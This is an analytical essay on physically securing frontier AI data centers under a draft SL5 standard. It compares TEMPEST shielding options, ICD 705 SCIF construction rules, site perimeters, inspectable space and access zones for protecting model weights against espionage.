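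Water also absorbs microwaves, so the problem is less severe than the cutoff alone would make it. At 10 GHz, a few centimeters of water remove 100 dB. At 1 GHz it takes two or three meters, so signals near that frequency are the hardest to stop, because they fit into the pipe and lose little on the way. A designer can split the flow into a bundle of moderately narrow tubes, long enough for the water to absorb what enters. Another solution is to run unbroken metal pipe from the shield to the equipment so that emissions never get inside the pipe, but a rubber hose at the rack would let them in. Both solutions take space and affect the pumps, so they belong in the cooling design.

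A shielded enclosure usually has a single connection to the building's ground, because currents that flow through several connections can carry signals out. To keep pipes from adding connections, the Communications Security Establishment wants a nonconducting section in each pipe within a meter of where it enters. It also recommends that all services enter through one metal plate with spare room for later additions. Moisture degrades the seams, and *Waveguide Feed-Thru*, a catalog from the manufacturer ETS-Lindgren, rules out one of the company's pipe fittings for chilled water.

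### Acceptance testing

A shield is hard to judge by eye, so testers put a transmitter on one side and a receiver on the other, then compare the reading with one taken without the wall in between. The NSA requires them to measure magnetic fields, electric fields and ordinary radio waves, at 13 combinations of field and frequency. They test around every door frame, duct, filter and accessible joint, and at least once in every 180 square feet of surface, including the floor and ceiling. The enclosure is rated by its worst reading, so one bad joint can make the room fail.

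For the 100-meter hall, that rule requires nearly 6,000 readings at about 450 places, not counting those at the doors and pipes. The floor is the hardest part to test. If the slab sits on the ground, nobody can hold an antenna underneath it, so the contractor has to find bad seams before the flooring covers them. NAVFAC lists weld inspection and a search with a leak detector among its field tests. For large or critical projects, it also suggests building an eight-foot cube on which the contractor can practice the welding, pipe entries and tests.

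Under the Canadian criteria, the contractor tests once when the bare shell is complete and again after all the finishes are in. A leak that appears only in the second test may be behind a finished wall. The agency also recommends a new test at least every five years, and whenever somebody adds an opening, changes a door or replaces a panel. In an AI data center, each new generation of chips could require new openings and therefore another test.

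### Ordinary secure rooms and NSA 94-106

A room built to ICD 705, the government's rules for rooms used in intelligence work, does not necessarily have this kind of shield. In Compliance found that contractors often treat ICD 705 and NSA 94-106 as interchangeable, although ICD 705 sets no shielding figures and does not refer to the NSA document. Its drawings show foil between two layers of drywall, turned six to eight inches onto the floor and ceiling, but builders add the foil only when a government TEMPEST specialist asks for it. The screws that hold the second layer of drywall pierce the foil. According to the manufacturer's data, the foil product named in the ICD 705 Tech Spec provides less than 100 dB of shielding above 1.5 GHz, even as an intact sample. ICD 705 also allows most pipes and ducts to pass through untreated, and often relies on the distance between the room and the edge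 of the property.

The slot rule supports this conclusion without any manufacturer's data, because foil that extends only a few inches across the floor leaves an opening nearly the size of the floor. But official expectations for SCIFs are rising. Adamo Security's *As RF requirements for SCIFs become standard* describes a 2023 Navy rule for shielding on every perimeter surface, and DAVIS Construction's *ICD 705 RF Shielding Requirements* (2025) refers to a newer ICD 705 requirement.

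Thiergart and colleagues therefore combine two standards of very different strength. They base the Red Zone on ICD 705 and add radio shielding around it. Inside, they want the Weight Enclave machines that process protected models housed in shielded racks meeting NSA 94-106.

They cite a third document for the building's TEMPEST measures, apparently by mistake. NSTISS's *Compromising Emanations Laboratory Test Requirements, Electromagnetics* (1992), better known as TEMPEST/1-92, describes how to measure the emissions of individual machines in a laboratory, one meter from the equipment. Its scope section reads: "This document does not apply to facilities." It lists separate guides to facility design and shielded enclosures, both confidential in 1992. About half of the released text is blacked out, including most of the emission limits, so a private builder could not use it to design a wall.

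TEMPEST/1-92 could still help an owner buy equipment. A machine that meets the strictest of its three levels is acceptable without a protected room, while machines at the other two levels need one. If chip makers sold accelerators that met the strictest level, the building would need less shielding. For construction, version 0.2 of the SL5 Standard could instead cite a document on enclosures or specify the required shielding in decibels at each frequency.

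### Building, room or rack

Owners can draw the shield's boundary in three places. The figures below are rough estimates for the same 100-meter hall, with 300 racks.

| | Whole hall | Room inside the hall | Individual racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 100 × 30 × 6 m | 10 × 5 × 3 m, about 12 racks | 300 racks, each 0.6 × 1.2 × 2.2 m |
| Metal surface | 7,600 m² | 190 m² | 2,800 m² in total |
| Doors | A few, with vestibules | One or two | 600, front and back |
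| Power, coolant and data entries | Main feeds only | Feeds for 12 racks | 300 separate sets |
| Floor | The whole slab, bare | A bare patch of slab | Metal base of each rack |

A shield around the whole hall leaves the layout inside free, and technicians can open a rack without breaking the shield. But it is far bigger than the enclosures that the usual specifications describe. A May 2026 US military specification for demountable TEMPEST enclosures, published through WBDG, a library of building criteria, covers sizes under 500 square feet, about a sixtieth of the area of this hall. Builders can make larger shields from welded steel, but these have more seams, move more and need more tests.

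The cost of a shield is roughly proportional to its surface area, so shielding a single room costs much less than shielding the whole building. This works when only a few machines need protection, such as those that store encryption keys. Training a leading model takes thousands of accelerators, which would fill many such rooms.

Shielding individual racks takes less metal than shielding the hall, but 600 rack doors have about three and a half kilometers of edge to seal, and each door wears out with use. Opening a door for a repair exposes only the machine inside, which is better than exposing the whole hall. If copper cables join neighboring racks, the owner has to enclose the racks together or replace the copper with fiber.

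It is also unclear how a rack would pass the NSA's test, which Thiergart and colleagues adopt without changes in their main text. Testers should preferably put the transmitter inside the enclosure, but a loaded rack has no space for an antenna. They could test an empty sample rack at the factory, as the NSA allows for enclosures that the contractor does not assemble on site. The buyer would then have to trust that the shipped racks match the sample and that nobody damaged the seals. The Communications Security Establishment approves the use of its own criteria for racks only case by case.

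The SL5 draft leaves open whether racks need the full NSA level or a lower one, and whether the Weight Enclave should have its own rack, room or building. For comparison, *EMP Protection Resilience Guidelines* (2019), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, suggests at least 30 dB of shielding up to 10 GHz to protect important equipment from an electromagnetic pulse. That multiplies the number of recordings a spy needs by only a thousand, so a search that would take 600 years behind 100 dB would take about half an hour behind 30 dB.

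A weaker rack may be enough inside a shielded building. Two separate shields roughly add their decibels, so a 50 dB rack in a 50 dB hall comes close to 100 dB. At 10 GHz, a 50 dB shield can have slots only about 0.05 millimeters long, but that is over 300 times the length that a 100 dB shield allows. With two shields, one failed door seal would also no longer expose everything. The decibels add only if the shields share no weakness, such as a cable that crosses both without a filter. The owner has to decide early how much of the shielding to build into the hall, because only the racks are easy to replace.

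### Adding a shield to a running hall

In a new hall, the shield's floor goes in first. The Canadian criteria call for a hard, clean, dry surface covered with plastic sheeting, then hardboard, then the steel panels, so that the metal never touches the slab. From the first panel onward, an electrical meter connected between the shield and the building sounds an alarm if the resistance drops below 20,000 ohms. If the isolation falls below the required value, all installation work stops until someone finds the cause. The contractor then puts up the walls and ceiling and fits the doors and filters, and other trades work inside the finished shell.

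In a running hall, the racks stand where the floor panels have to go. A loaded AI rack can weigh well over a ton. To clear the slab, the owner has to shut down a row, drain its coolant, disconnect its power and fiber, and move the racks and the hoses and cable trays around them. Crews could work strip by strip, but they would have to join each new strip to the last without a gap, a few meters from running machines. Welding throws off sparks and smoke, and grinding leaves metal dust that can short-circuit electronics.

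Busbars (thick metal bars that carry power along the rows), coolant pipes, cable trays and sprinklers hang above the racks. If the new shielded ceiling goes above them, installers have to work in the narrow space under the roof and seal the shield around every support rod. If it goes below them, each power and coolant connection to a rack needs its own filter or waveguide where it passes through the ceiling. Installers could instead take everything down and rehang it from the new ceiling.

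The walls are easier to reach, but large pipes and feeders already pass through them at many points. The crew has to cut into each pipe or feeder to fit a sealed entry, and it cannot cut a live busbar or a pipe full of coolant while the hall depends on it. Steel columns that run from slab to roof also cross the shield twice. Electricians have bonded the racks, trays and pipes to the building's ground for safety, often at hundreds of points. To isolate the shield, the crew has to find every connection and reroute it to the single permitted point.

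An owner could avoid most of this work by covering the outside of the walls and roof with metal and leaving the floor unshielded. Soil and concrete weaken radio waves somewhat, and a listener cannot easily get under the slab. But waves could pass through the concrete under the walls and come up outside, all the way around the building. This five-sided shield might be worth having against a distant antenna, but it would not meet a 100 dB requirement at high frequencies.

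Planners can prevent many of these difficulties before construction begins. For a welded shield, NAVFAC wants drawings that show every opening in the walls, floor and ceiling, with a schedule of every filter. The Navy training slides *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Special Access Program Facilities (SAPF)* (Lynch and Heup, 2024) direct project teams to get the TEMPEST requirements during planning and write them into the construction documents.

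Operators can add several parts of the protection after construction. Technicians can replace copper links with fiber during ordinary maintenance. They can fit filters to power lines if the electrical room has space for them and each line can be switched off in turn. Contractors can build a small shielded room from demountable panels in a cleared corner of the hall while the rest of the hall keeps running, as long as the corner has enough headroom and a bare slab.

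Shielded racks are the easiest kind of shielding to add to a hall that already holds machines, because the owner replaces the racks anyway when the chips change. The new racks still have to fit the rows, and a cabinet with thick doors, filters and pipe fittings is larger and heavier than a plain one. Chip makers now sell their newest systems as complete racks, so the shield has to come from the same maker or go around the outside of the rack. An owner who expects to need shielded racks can check the aisle widths, the floor's strength and the space around each pipe connection before the next generation of chips arrives.

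## What SCIF construction standards require

Shielding keeps signals inside a building but does not stop a burglar or somebody listening at the wall. For those threats, Thiergart and colleagues turned to the rules that US intelligence agencies use for their own secure rooms. The agencies restrict their most sensitive intelligence, called sensitive compartmented information (SCI), to specially approved people. *ICD 705 SCIFs*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, allows SCI to be processed, stored, used or discussed only in an accredited Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility (SCIF), which can be a single room or an entire building.

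Two longer documents add detail to the directive. ODNI's *Physical and Technical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), known as ICS 705-1, sets the standards in nine pages. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021), usually called the Tech Spec, gives builders detailed instructions for meeting them, including the spacing of screws. Version 1.5.1 of the Tech Spec is still in force, according to the property firm Cushman & Wakefield's *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026), although a revision is coming.

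### Approval before design

The accrediting official is the government officer who approves a SCIF's design and later the finished facility. The Tech Spec advises owners to agree their security plans with this official before they design the building, order materials or sign contracts. A site security manager must then write a construction security plan, which sets out who may build the facility, with what materials and under what supervision. The accrediting official must approve this plan before the owner awards a construction contract, and the final design before anyone starts building.

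This sequence would be awkward for an AI company, because developers buy power and cooling equipment during design. A company that brought in a security official after buying that equipment might already have fixed the size and position of the largest openings in the walls.

*Concept to Clearance* (Brown, Ramirez and Bonham, 2026), a presentation by architects at the engineering firm AECOM, puts the request for bids last in the planning sequence, after the risk assessment, security plan, checklists and concept approval. The architects also want contractors to "build to the drawings" rather than "build to ICD 705." A contractor who has to interpret the rules may get them wrong, and the mistake may be inside a wall before anyone notices.

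The approvals also delay the installation of computers, which Brown and colleagues place after construction, in a stage called interim accreditation. By then, a data center's chips may already be waiting in a warehouse. At Lee and Greenbaum's rate of depreciation, a hall's worth of 21,600 accelerators would lose about $18 million in value each month. Cushman & Wakefield estimates that planning, construction and accreditation together take 12 to 24 months or longer. The firm sells advice on such projects, so it has a reason to urge clients to start early. But if its estimate is even roughly right, a company could not plan and build a new SCIF within the six months that the SL5 Task Force allows for switching to SL5.

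### Walls, floors and vaults

The kind of wall a SCIF needs depends mainly on how its occupants store classified material. In closed storage, they lock everything in approved safes before leaving, while in open storage they may leave material out on desks, shelves or computers. A data hall that runs protected models would presumably count as open storage, because operators can't lock working racks in safes. The wall also depends on whether the site has outer layers of protection, such as a fence with a controlled gate.

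| | Layers, from outside to inside | Where builders use it |
|---|---|---|
| Wall A | Drywall, studs with sound insulation, two layers of drywall | Closed storage, rooms staffed around the clock, and open storage with outer layers |
| Wall B | As Wall A, with steel mesh fixed to the inner side of the studs | Open storage without outer layers |
| Wall C | Two layers of drywall, studs, half-inch plywood, drywall | Open storage without outer layers |

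Each layer of drywall is five-eighths of an inch thick, so Wall A is about five and a half inches thick. It is a sturdy office partition, but a person with a saw could probably cut through it in a few minutes. The mesh in Wall B makes this harder. Builders weld it to every stud at six-inch intervals, or fasten it at the same spacing with hardened screws and washers.

ODNI wants a SCIF's perimeter to resist entry and to show visible evidence if anyone breaks through. Builders therefore have to finish and paint the walls from the true floor to the true ceiling, including the parts hidden by a raised floor or ceiling tiles. The walls only have to delay an intruder. For many SCIFs abroad, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center requires five minutes of protection against forced entry and refers builders to Walls B and C. Guards also have five minutes to respond to an alarm at a US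 open-storage SCIF without outer layers, so the wall should hold an intruder for about as long as the guards take to arrive.

The floor and ceiling have to meet the same standards as the walls for resisting forced entry and blocking sound. A data hall's concrete slab should pass easily. A roof of thin steel decking might not, and reinforcing it from below would mean working among the busbars and pipes that hang above the racks. ODNI also forbids anchoring walls to a raised floor or a false ceiling. Some data halls have raised floors with air or cables running underneath, so a new partition there has to go down to the slab.

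The Tech Spec calls for vaults to have at least eight inches of reinforced concrete in the walls, floor and ceiling, with steel rods five-eighths of an inch thick every six inches in both directions. Ordinary SCIFs in the United States do not need a vault, but open storage in the most dangerous foreign locations does.

A vault the size of a data hall would need columns among the racks, because an eight-inch concrete ceiling can span only about six or seven meters without beams. For the 100-meter hall in the shielding examples, that ceiling would weigh about 1,500 tons. A small vault for encryption keys is more practical. Owners can buy approved modular vaults, or line a room with quarter-inch steel plates if the building's structure rules out concrete. The floor needs steel plates too if it has less than six inches of reinforced concrete. Pouring an eight-inch floor slab instead of a six-inch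 one across the whole hall would take about 150 cubic meters more concrete, or roughly 20 truckloads, which is a small expense during construction.

### Doors, windows and openings

A SCIF may have only one primary door, which must have an approved combination lock and an access control device. Other doors are allowed only for a reason such as a fire code requirement. Emergency-only exits must not open from outside, must be alarmed around the clock and must sound a local alarm when opened. Hinge pins must not be removable from outside, and every pedestrian door must close by itself.

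Racks need bigger doors, and the Tech Spec permits roll-up doors of steel at least 18 gauge thick (a little over a millimeter) if they have deadbolts on both sides and an alarm. At a loading entrance, the vestibule that Thiergart and colleagues require would have to hold a rack and the crew moving it. Their list of locations includes exits, so read literally, it would put interlocking doors on emergency exits, where they could trap people in a fire. A later draft should clarify this.

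Builders should avoid windows where they can, especially on the ground floor. Any window has to be fixed shut, and if it is within 18 feet of the ground, it needs an alarm and protection against forced entry. Data halls rarely have windows, so these rules rarely affect them.

Openings for services are a bigger concern. The Tech Spec tells builders to keep them to a minimum and includes these rules:

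- Electrical utilities should enter at a single point.
- Pipes and cables that serve other parts of the building may not pass through the SCIF unless the accrediting official approves a way to reduce the risk.
- Vents and ducts larger than 96 square inches need steel bars or grilles to keep people from crawling in, unless one side is under six inches. The duct also needs a hatch so that inspectors can check the bars.
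- Telecommunications cables should enter through a single opening, as far as possible. Staff have to label each cable with its exact use and remove dead wires, or strip and ground them.

Builders may also install spare conduits for later use if they fill them with sound-absorbing material and cap the ends. This is useful in a building that will hold several generations of chips, because opening a capped conduit is easier than cutting a new hole in a finished perimeter.

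### Sound, alarms and radio shielding

A wall's sound transmission class (STC) rating is higher the more sound the wall blocks. Most SCIFs need STC 45, at which a person outside may faintly hear loud speech but can't understand it. Rooms with amplified speech, such as conference centers, need STC 50. To test a wall, technicians place a loudspeaker six feet from it and check the sound at several points on the other side, including near the doors and air vents.

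These acoustic rules protect conversations from accidental overhearing. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center says they are not meant to stop deliberate interception with technical equipment, so they give no assurance against a sensitive microphone that picks up the whine of a power supply. The Center waives them for closed-storage areas where nobody discusses secrets. In a data hall, the sound rating would mainly protect the conversations of people who work there, and machine noise would cover much of their speech anyway.

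An unoccupied SCIF must have an intrusion alarm, with switches on the doors and motion sensors inside. To test the sensors, a person walks four steps at one step a second, pauses, and walks four more. Testers repeat this throughout the room from different directions, and the alarm must sound in at least three of every four trials. In a data hall, racks taller than a person block the view between rows, so nearly every aisle would need its own sensor. Hot exhaust air may also set off infrared sensors, and the owner must find the cause if there is more than one false alarm in 30 days.

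Guards have to respond within 15 minutes for closed storage. For open storage, they have 15 minutes if the site has outer layers of protection and five if it does not.

A TEMPEST specialist orders radio shielding only if the room's signals would still be too strong at the edge of the area the owner can inspect. ODNI advises owners to install any shielding during initial construction "as costs are significantly higher to retrofit." Shielding is the only protection in ICS 705-1 that comes with such a warning.

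### A data hall under the same rules

Most of these rules suit offices, where people read documents and talk. Counting the openings that the 100-meter hall needs for its 300 racks and 65 megawatts helps show how well the rules fit an AI data center. The count below uses simple design assumptions, and a real hall could differ a good deal.

Supplying the hall with 65 megawatts at 480 volts takes about 78,000 amperes in each of three conductors. A feeder rated at 4,000 amperes usually carries up to 3,200 continuously, so the hall needs 25 feeders. A second set, to keep the racks running if one supply fails, brings the total to 50.

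Cooling water that warms by 10°C has to flow at about 1,550 liters a second to remove the heat. A pipe 30 centimeters across carries about 140 liters a second when the water moves at two meters a second, so the hall needs 11 pipes in and 11 out, with no spare capacity.

If each accelerator has one two-fiber optical data link to a switch in another hall, the 21,600 links need 43,200 fibers, or 50 cables of 864 fibers each.

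The comparison is with a 200-square-meter office SCIF for about 20 people.

| | Office SCIF | Data hall |
|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 200 m² | 3,000 m² |
| Electrical load | 20 kW | 65,000 kW |
| Power feeders | 1 | 50 |
| Coolant pipes | 0 | 22 |
| Air ducts | 2 | 2 |
| Data cables | 2 | 50 |
| Sprinklers, drains, alarm and control lines | 3 | 20 |
| Total openings, if each has its own hole | 8 | 144 |

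The hall has 18 times as many openings as the office but also 15 times the floor area, so the number of openings alone does not prevent it from meeting the standard. A builder who can properly seal the office's eight openings can seal the hall's 144, given enough time and inspectors. The hall differs more in the size of its openings and what passes through them. It uses more than 200 times as much power per square meter as the office. Most of its feeders and pipes are metal, and the Tech Spec warns that metal crossing the perimeter may need grounding or a nonconducting section.

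The hall conflicts most clearly with the recommendation that power enter at a single point. Data center operators like to bring in their two supplies by separate routes, so that one fire or digging accident cannot cut both. An accrediting official could accept two entries, but each would need its own protection. Alternatively, the owner could bring the power in at 13,800 volts, which would take about ten feeders instead of 50, and put the transformers inside the perimeter. The transformers would take up floor space, and the electricians who maintain them would have to work inside the secure area.

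Air cooling would be much harder to reconcile with the rules. The count assumes that all the heat leaves in water and that any air-cooling units stand inside the hall. If 15% of the heat left in air through openings in the walls, the hall would need nearly 700 cubic meters of air a second. At a moderate 2.5 meters a second, the supply and return openings would cover about 540 square meters, a third of the wall area, and each would need bars and soundproofing. The liquid cooling of new AI racks therefore makes an ordinary SCIF perimeter easier to build, although it makes shielding harder.

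Another way to reduce the number of openings is to put the perimeter around the entire building. Fibers between halls would then stay inside it, and the rule against passing services through to other rooms would matter much less. The Tech Spec provides for SCIFs of this kind, with the access checks moved to the building's outer doors. But pumps, switchgear and their maintenance crews would also be inside, so each mechanic would need clearance or an escort.

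### What the SL5 draft adopts

Thiergart and colleagues apply ICD 705 to "SL5-protected information" (the protected models and related secrets) instead of classified information. They leave open which parts of the directive a Red Zone must follow, because that depends on whether the owner wants to protect only weights and keys or also prevent sabotage and the theft of research ideas. They adopt the sound ratings and alarm rules.

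They are stricter than the Tech Spec in several places. They ban windows unless a safety code requires them. They require radio shielding for every Red Zone, while the Tech Spec leaves that decision to a specialist. They also require outer layers of protection but still list a five-minute response time for open storage, whereas a US SCIF with such layers would be allowed 15 minutes.

But they do not specify a wall type. The Tech Spec lets an open-storage SCIF with outer layers use Wall A, so an owner could put a Red Zone behind three sheets of drywall and claim to have followed the draft. The shielding would add some metal, but the wall would still be a weak barrier against an operation with a budget of up to a billion dollars. Version 0.2 could easily fix this by specifying Wall B, Wall C or concrete.

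The draft also has the company's chief security officer or site security manager approve the result, instead of a government accrediting official. Thiergart and colleagues list this change among their open questions and doubt whether private self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

In the government's system, the site security manager carries out the security plan and must report any violation to the accrediting official within three business days. Under the draft, the same manager could supervise the work and then accredit it, which is good reason for concern. ODNI's *SCIF Pre-Construction Checklist* prohibits the general contractor from employing the site security manager because of the conflict of interest. A chief security officer is more independent, but still answers to executives who want the hall open. An accrediting official can suspend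 a SCIF's accreditation, and its occupants must then move all the sensitive material to another SCIF. The equivalent at an AI company would be to remove the weights from a running hall, leaving the machines without their main work.

The Tech Spec gives the accrediting official much discretion, for example to accept a substitute for a required measure or to decide that a fence justifies a lighter wall. That discretion is sensible when the official is an outsider, but a company that certifies itself will be tempted to approve cheap substitutes.

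Using government officials would also be difficult, because ODNI requires an accrediting official to sponsor a SCIF before planning starts, and a company without classified work has no obvious official to ask. A possible compromise is an outside auditor whom the company pays but who is free to publish a refusal. Companies that run SCIFs for the government already have to keep a current certificate for their alarms from the testing organization UL, which is a limited precedent.

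### SCIFs in finished buildings

SCIF rules cover renovations as well as new construction, which makes them weaker evidence for building security in from the start. The Tech Spec lets builders keep an existing wall of brick, concrete or cinderblock if it is strong enough to meet the standard. Many data centers have concrete outer walls, so part of the perimeter may already be in place.

ODNI's checklist starts by distinguishing new buildings from changes to existing ones. For an existing building, it has checkboxes for walls, structural work, raised floors, backup power, cable trays, computer-room air conditioners and radio shielding. This separate part of the form suggests that renovation is routine. If people are working in a SCIF during the renovation, the builders must put up barriers between them and the construction crew.

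Officials can also approve mitigations, which are alternatives that protect at least as well as the standard method. For instance, a thick layer of sound-absorbing material might replace a heavier wall, or noise generators might mask voices near a duct. Some items, such as combination locks that the government has tested against a particular specification, have no substitute.

If a project can't meet a standard or mitigate the shortfall, the head of the agency or a deputy can grant a waiver. The request must describe the remaining risk and include the date when the facility will meet the standard. Other agencies then no longer have to accept the SCIF as their own. An agency also needs a waiver to exceed a standard.

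Some SCIFs do not depend on a building. The Pentagon plans to produce about 50 mobile ones to help defense companies (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon kicks off pursuit of mobile SCIFs to aid defense companies*). The Tech Spec allows containers and prefabricated structures but warns that they may need modification even when manufacturers claim otherwise. A prefabricated room would not hold 300 racks, but it might suit the encryption keys or the staff who handle them.

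So it seems an owner could add a drywall-and-mesh perimeter, with its doors, bars and alarms, to a finished hall, though this would require a difficult closure. ODNI singled out shielding as the exception. When officials moved to require more shielding in 2025, the law firm Holland & Knight (2025) expected many existing SCIFs to need a complete rebuild.

When an agency extends a SCIF on a foreign site outside an ambassador's authority, and the new area was not already controlled at the Secret level, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center requires "maximum demolition" of that area before construction. This is presumably meant to remove anything hidden there. The chapter on SCIFs in the United States has no such rule, so an owner there may keep walls that unsupervised crews built. An AI company that expects the attention of a foreign intelligence service would have to decide which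 approach suits its own data hall.

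## Site, perimeter and access zones

The wall of a secure room delays a burglar for a few minutes at most, so most of the protection has to come from what surrounds the room. This includes guards and sensors, which an owner can improve at any time. The land, the neighbors and the arrangement of the rooms matter as much, and the owner settles most of these when buying the site and laying out the building.

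### How layers buy time

Security in depth is the Tech Spec's term for layered protection. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center defines it as anything that makes it more likely that an intruder will be detected before entering the SCIF. One layer is enough, and it can be a compound with its own US response force, a building with its own access controls, an alarmed office area around the SCIF, or a fence with a controlled gate. SCIFs outside the United States must have at least one layer.

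Suppose a data center has all the common layers: a fence, a controlled building, a controlled area inside it and then the secure room. An intruder needs one minute to cut the fence, one to cross the yard, two to force the building's door, one to cross the controlled area and five to break through the secure room's wall, for a total of ten minutes. Guards arrive five minutes after the first alarm.

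If a sensor on the fence detects an intruder starting to cut through, the guards arrive five minutes before the intruder gets in. If the first sensor is on the building's door and goes off when it opens, they arrive one minute before. If the only sensors are inside the secure room, they arrive five minutes late. A barrier outside the first sensor doesn't give the guards any more time, because the intruder can get through it undetected, however long that takes.

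A fence counts as security in depth even without sensors, so a SCIF with open storage behind one is allowed the longer response time of 15 minutes. In this example, guards who took 15 minutes would arrive five minutes too late even if the fence had a sensor, so Thiergart and colleagues have good reason to keep the five-minute limit.

Layers also reduce the number of people who come near the room. The Department of Defense's *SCIF/SAPF Planning, Design, and Construction* (2023), the US military's building criteria for secure rooms, tells designers to group rooms by security level, so that people pass through increasingly strict checks on the way in. The most secure area should be in the center of a large building, on an upper floor or in the basement, and people should enter it through the next most secure area. Nobody should have to cross it to reach a less secure room or a fire exit, because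 they would need an escort. Racks that weigh over a ton make an upper floor awkward for a data hall, but a designer can put the hall in the center, surrounded by offices and workshops.

### Inspectable space

Layers of this kind stop people from getting in. Against someone listening from outside, the owner needs inspectable space. The Department of Defense defines this as the three-dimensional space around the equipment where it would be impractical to exploit the equipment's emissions, or where the owner has legal authority to find and remove a listening device. It can include:

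- parking areas that the organization owns or randomly inspects every day
- public roads where nobody may park
- thick woods or undeveloped land that vehicles cannot easily enter
- places where US security staff can go at any hour without notice.

The military can arrange most of these on its own bases. A private company can search its own parking lot, but it has no power to search a van on a public road, and would have to persuade the local government to ban parking there. The space is three-dimensional, so it also includes the floors above and below. If a company rents the third floor of a building, an eavesdropper's equipment could be four meters above its racks.

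The TEMPEST specialist's decision on shielding depends on where this space ends, so the same room may need none on one site and a great deal on another. The Department of Defense says that facilities on US bases normally need only to keep secret and ordinary equipment apart. A facility may need more if it is off base, is close to a foreign organization, or shares a wall, floor or ceiling with a non-government tenant.

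### What distance is worth

Far from a source, moving the listener from distance d1 to distance d2 weakens the signal by:

loss in dB = 20 × log₁₀ (d2 ÷ d1)

Moving an eavesdropper from 20 meters to 200 meters away weakens the field to a tenth of its strength, a reduction of 20 × log₁₀(10), or 20 dB. The eavesdropper then needs about 100 times as many recordings. To match a 100 dB shield by distance alone, the owner would have to move the eavesdropper from 20 meters to 2,000 kilometers away.

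Adding land is also an expensive way to weaken the signal. A 20-meter margin around the 100-by-30-meter hall of the earlier examples takes about one hectare. Widening the margin to 200 meters weakens the signal by 20 dB but takes about 21.5 hectares, and another 20 dB would take a two-kilometer margin and more than 16 square kilometers. The spy can also recover 20 dB with better equipment. At 1 GHz, a dish about a meter and a half across collects roughly 100 times as much power as a simple antenna, although it is harder to hide.

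Distance weakens the signal more at low frequencies. Below about 2 MHz, a listener 20 meters away is still in the region close to the source, where the magnetic field of a small source falls with the cube of the distance. At 10 kHz, moving the listener from 20 to 200 meters therefore weakens the signal by about 60 dB. The decibels lost to distance add to those lost to shielding. If a spy's search for a single weight would take a little over two days behind 50 dB of shielding, it would take more than seven months from ten times as far away behind the same shielding.

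Thiergart and colleagues have not yet decided which TEMPEST zone class a Red Zone should belong to, and therefore how much distance from an eavesdropper a company may count on. Once that is decided, a company with a large plot could order a weaker shield, though the extra land would not protect against signals conducted along a power line or a pipe.

### Neighbors and shared buildings

The National Counterintelligence and Security Center calls it critical to find out who else occupies a SCIF's building and the buildings next to it. It also says a site near the diplomatic offices of a country with strong technical spying may need extra protection. A company can check its neighbors before it buys, but it has little control over who moves in afterward, while governments have more. *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026) describes how US officials shut down a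 Chinese-owned data facility near a nuclear missile base in Wyoming in 2024 because they feared surveillance.

Shah and Feldman are mainly concerned with tenants who share a building. In colocation, several companies rent racks in one data center and share its electricity, cooling and network connections. By their figures, more than 90% of the world's public data centers work this way, and these hold about a fifth of global computing capacity. An American developer could be training a model one rack away from a Chinese company that is subject to Beijing's intelligence laws. Short-term contractors who come in to swap servers could also plant a device nearby. Landlords seldom say who the other tenants are, and with vacancies near zero, companies have little choice about where they rent.

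An owner who takes over a whole colocation building can remove the other tenants, but the services built for them remain. Security Magazine notes that in an existing building, some ducts may run through the space meant for a SCIF without serving it. The owner then has to reroute them or get approval for another way to protect them.

Thiergart and colleagues allow the SL5 Network, the isolated network that carries protected work, to extend to remote offices, for example in San Francisco, if the offices meet the same building rules. A floor in an office tower has almost no inspectable space, so the rooms where researchers work could need more shielding than the data center does.

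The choice of country is just as hard to change. *The National Security Implications of Building Frontier AI Data Centers Overseas* (2026), from Brookings, warns that decisions about where to build could create dependencies that are costly or impossible to reverse. A foreign government may have a legal right to demand data or alter how a site operates, and the same government grants the company's right to search the land around its building.

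### Red Zones and Black Zones

Inside the site, Thiergart and colleagues separate the Red Zones from Black Zones, which have no network path to protected information and can be in the same building. The terms come from the military, where red equipment and wiring handle unencrypted secrets, and black equipment and wiring handle encrypted or unclassified data.

Because zones are defined by network access, a room's zone depends on how the machinery inside it is connected. If a cooling pump's controller sends temperature readings to the SL5 Network so that software can slow the chips when the water gets too warm, the controller has a network path to the protected systems, and the pump room has to be a Red Zone. To keep the room black, the owner needs a separate network for the building's controls. The draft does not settle whether a one-way data link would count as a path.

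The plot also affects how large a protected system can be. A Weight Enclave has to fit inside one building, and data transfers too large for its limited network connection have to leave on encrypted drives. A site with room for four medium-sized buildings may therefore be worse for training a leading model than a site with the same power supply and room for one large building.

### Getting through the door

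People enter a Red Zone through a vestibule with interlocked doors. After the first door closes, the system checks that only one person is inside and confirms who it is before unlocking the second door. Thiergart and colleagues require at least two kinds of proof of identity and sensors that detect a second person. If either check fails, the vestibule can hold the person until a guard arrives.

A vestibule guards against people who walk in behind a colleague, which better locks cannot do. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center requires automatic access systems to admit an unauthorized person no more than once in 10,000 attempts and to reject an authorized one no more than once in 1,000, but these limits apply only to people the system checks.

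The SL5 draft replaces government clearances with five sensitivity levels for staff. People at the highest level may enter a Red Zone unescorted, while everyone else, including a supplier's engineer, needs a continuous escort from that level and a log of what they do. Two authorized people must be present in the zone at all times. A company can adopt this two-person rule in a day if it has enough vetted people, so staffing is the limiting factor.

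Cameras would make such a log more reliable. Military SCIFs are not allowed to have cameras inside, or any that can see in, presumably because a camera could record secret documents or be taken over by a spy. A data hall has few documents on display, so an AI company might reasonably choose to install cameras.

### Replacing a cooling pump

Where the machinery is placed matters a lot during routine repairs, such as when the manufacturer's technician comes to replace a vibrating pump that sends cooled water to the racks.

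If the pump is in a plant room in the Black Zone, the technician shows identification at the gate, closes the valves on either side of the pump and replaces it while a spare runs. Because the water reaches the hall through sealed pipes in the wall, the technician never comes near a rack, and an ordinary background check is enough.

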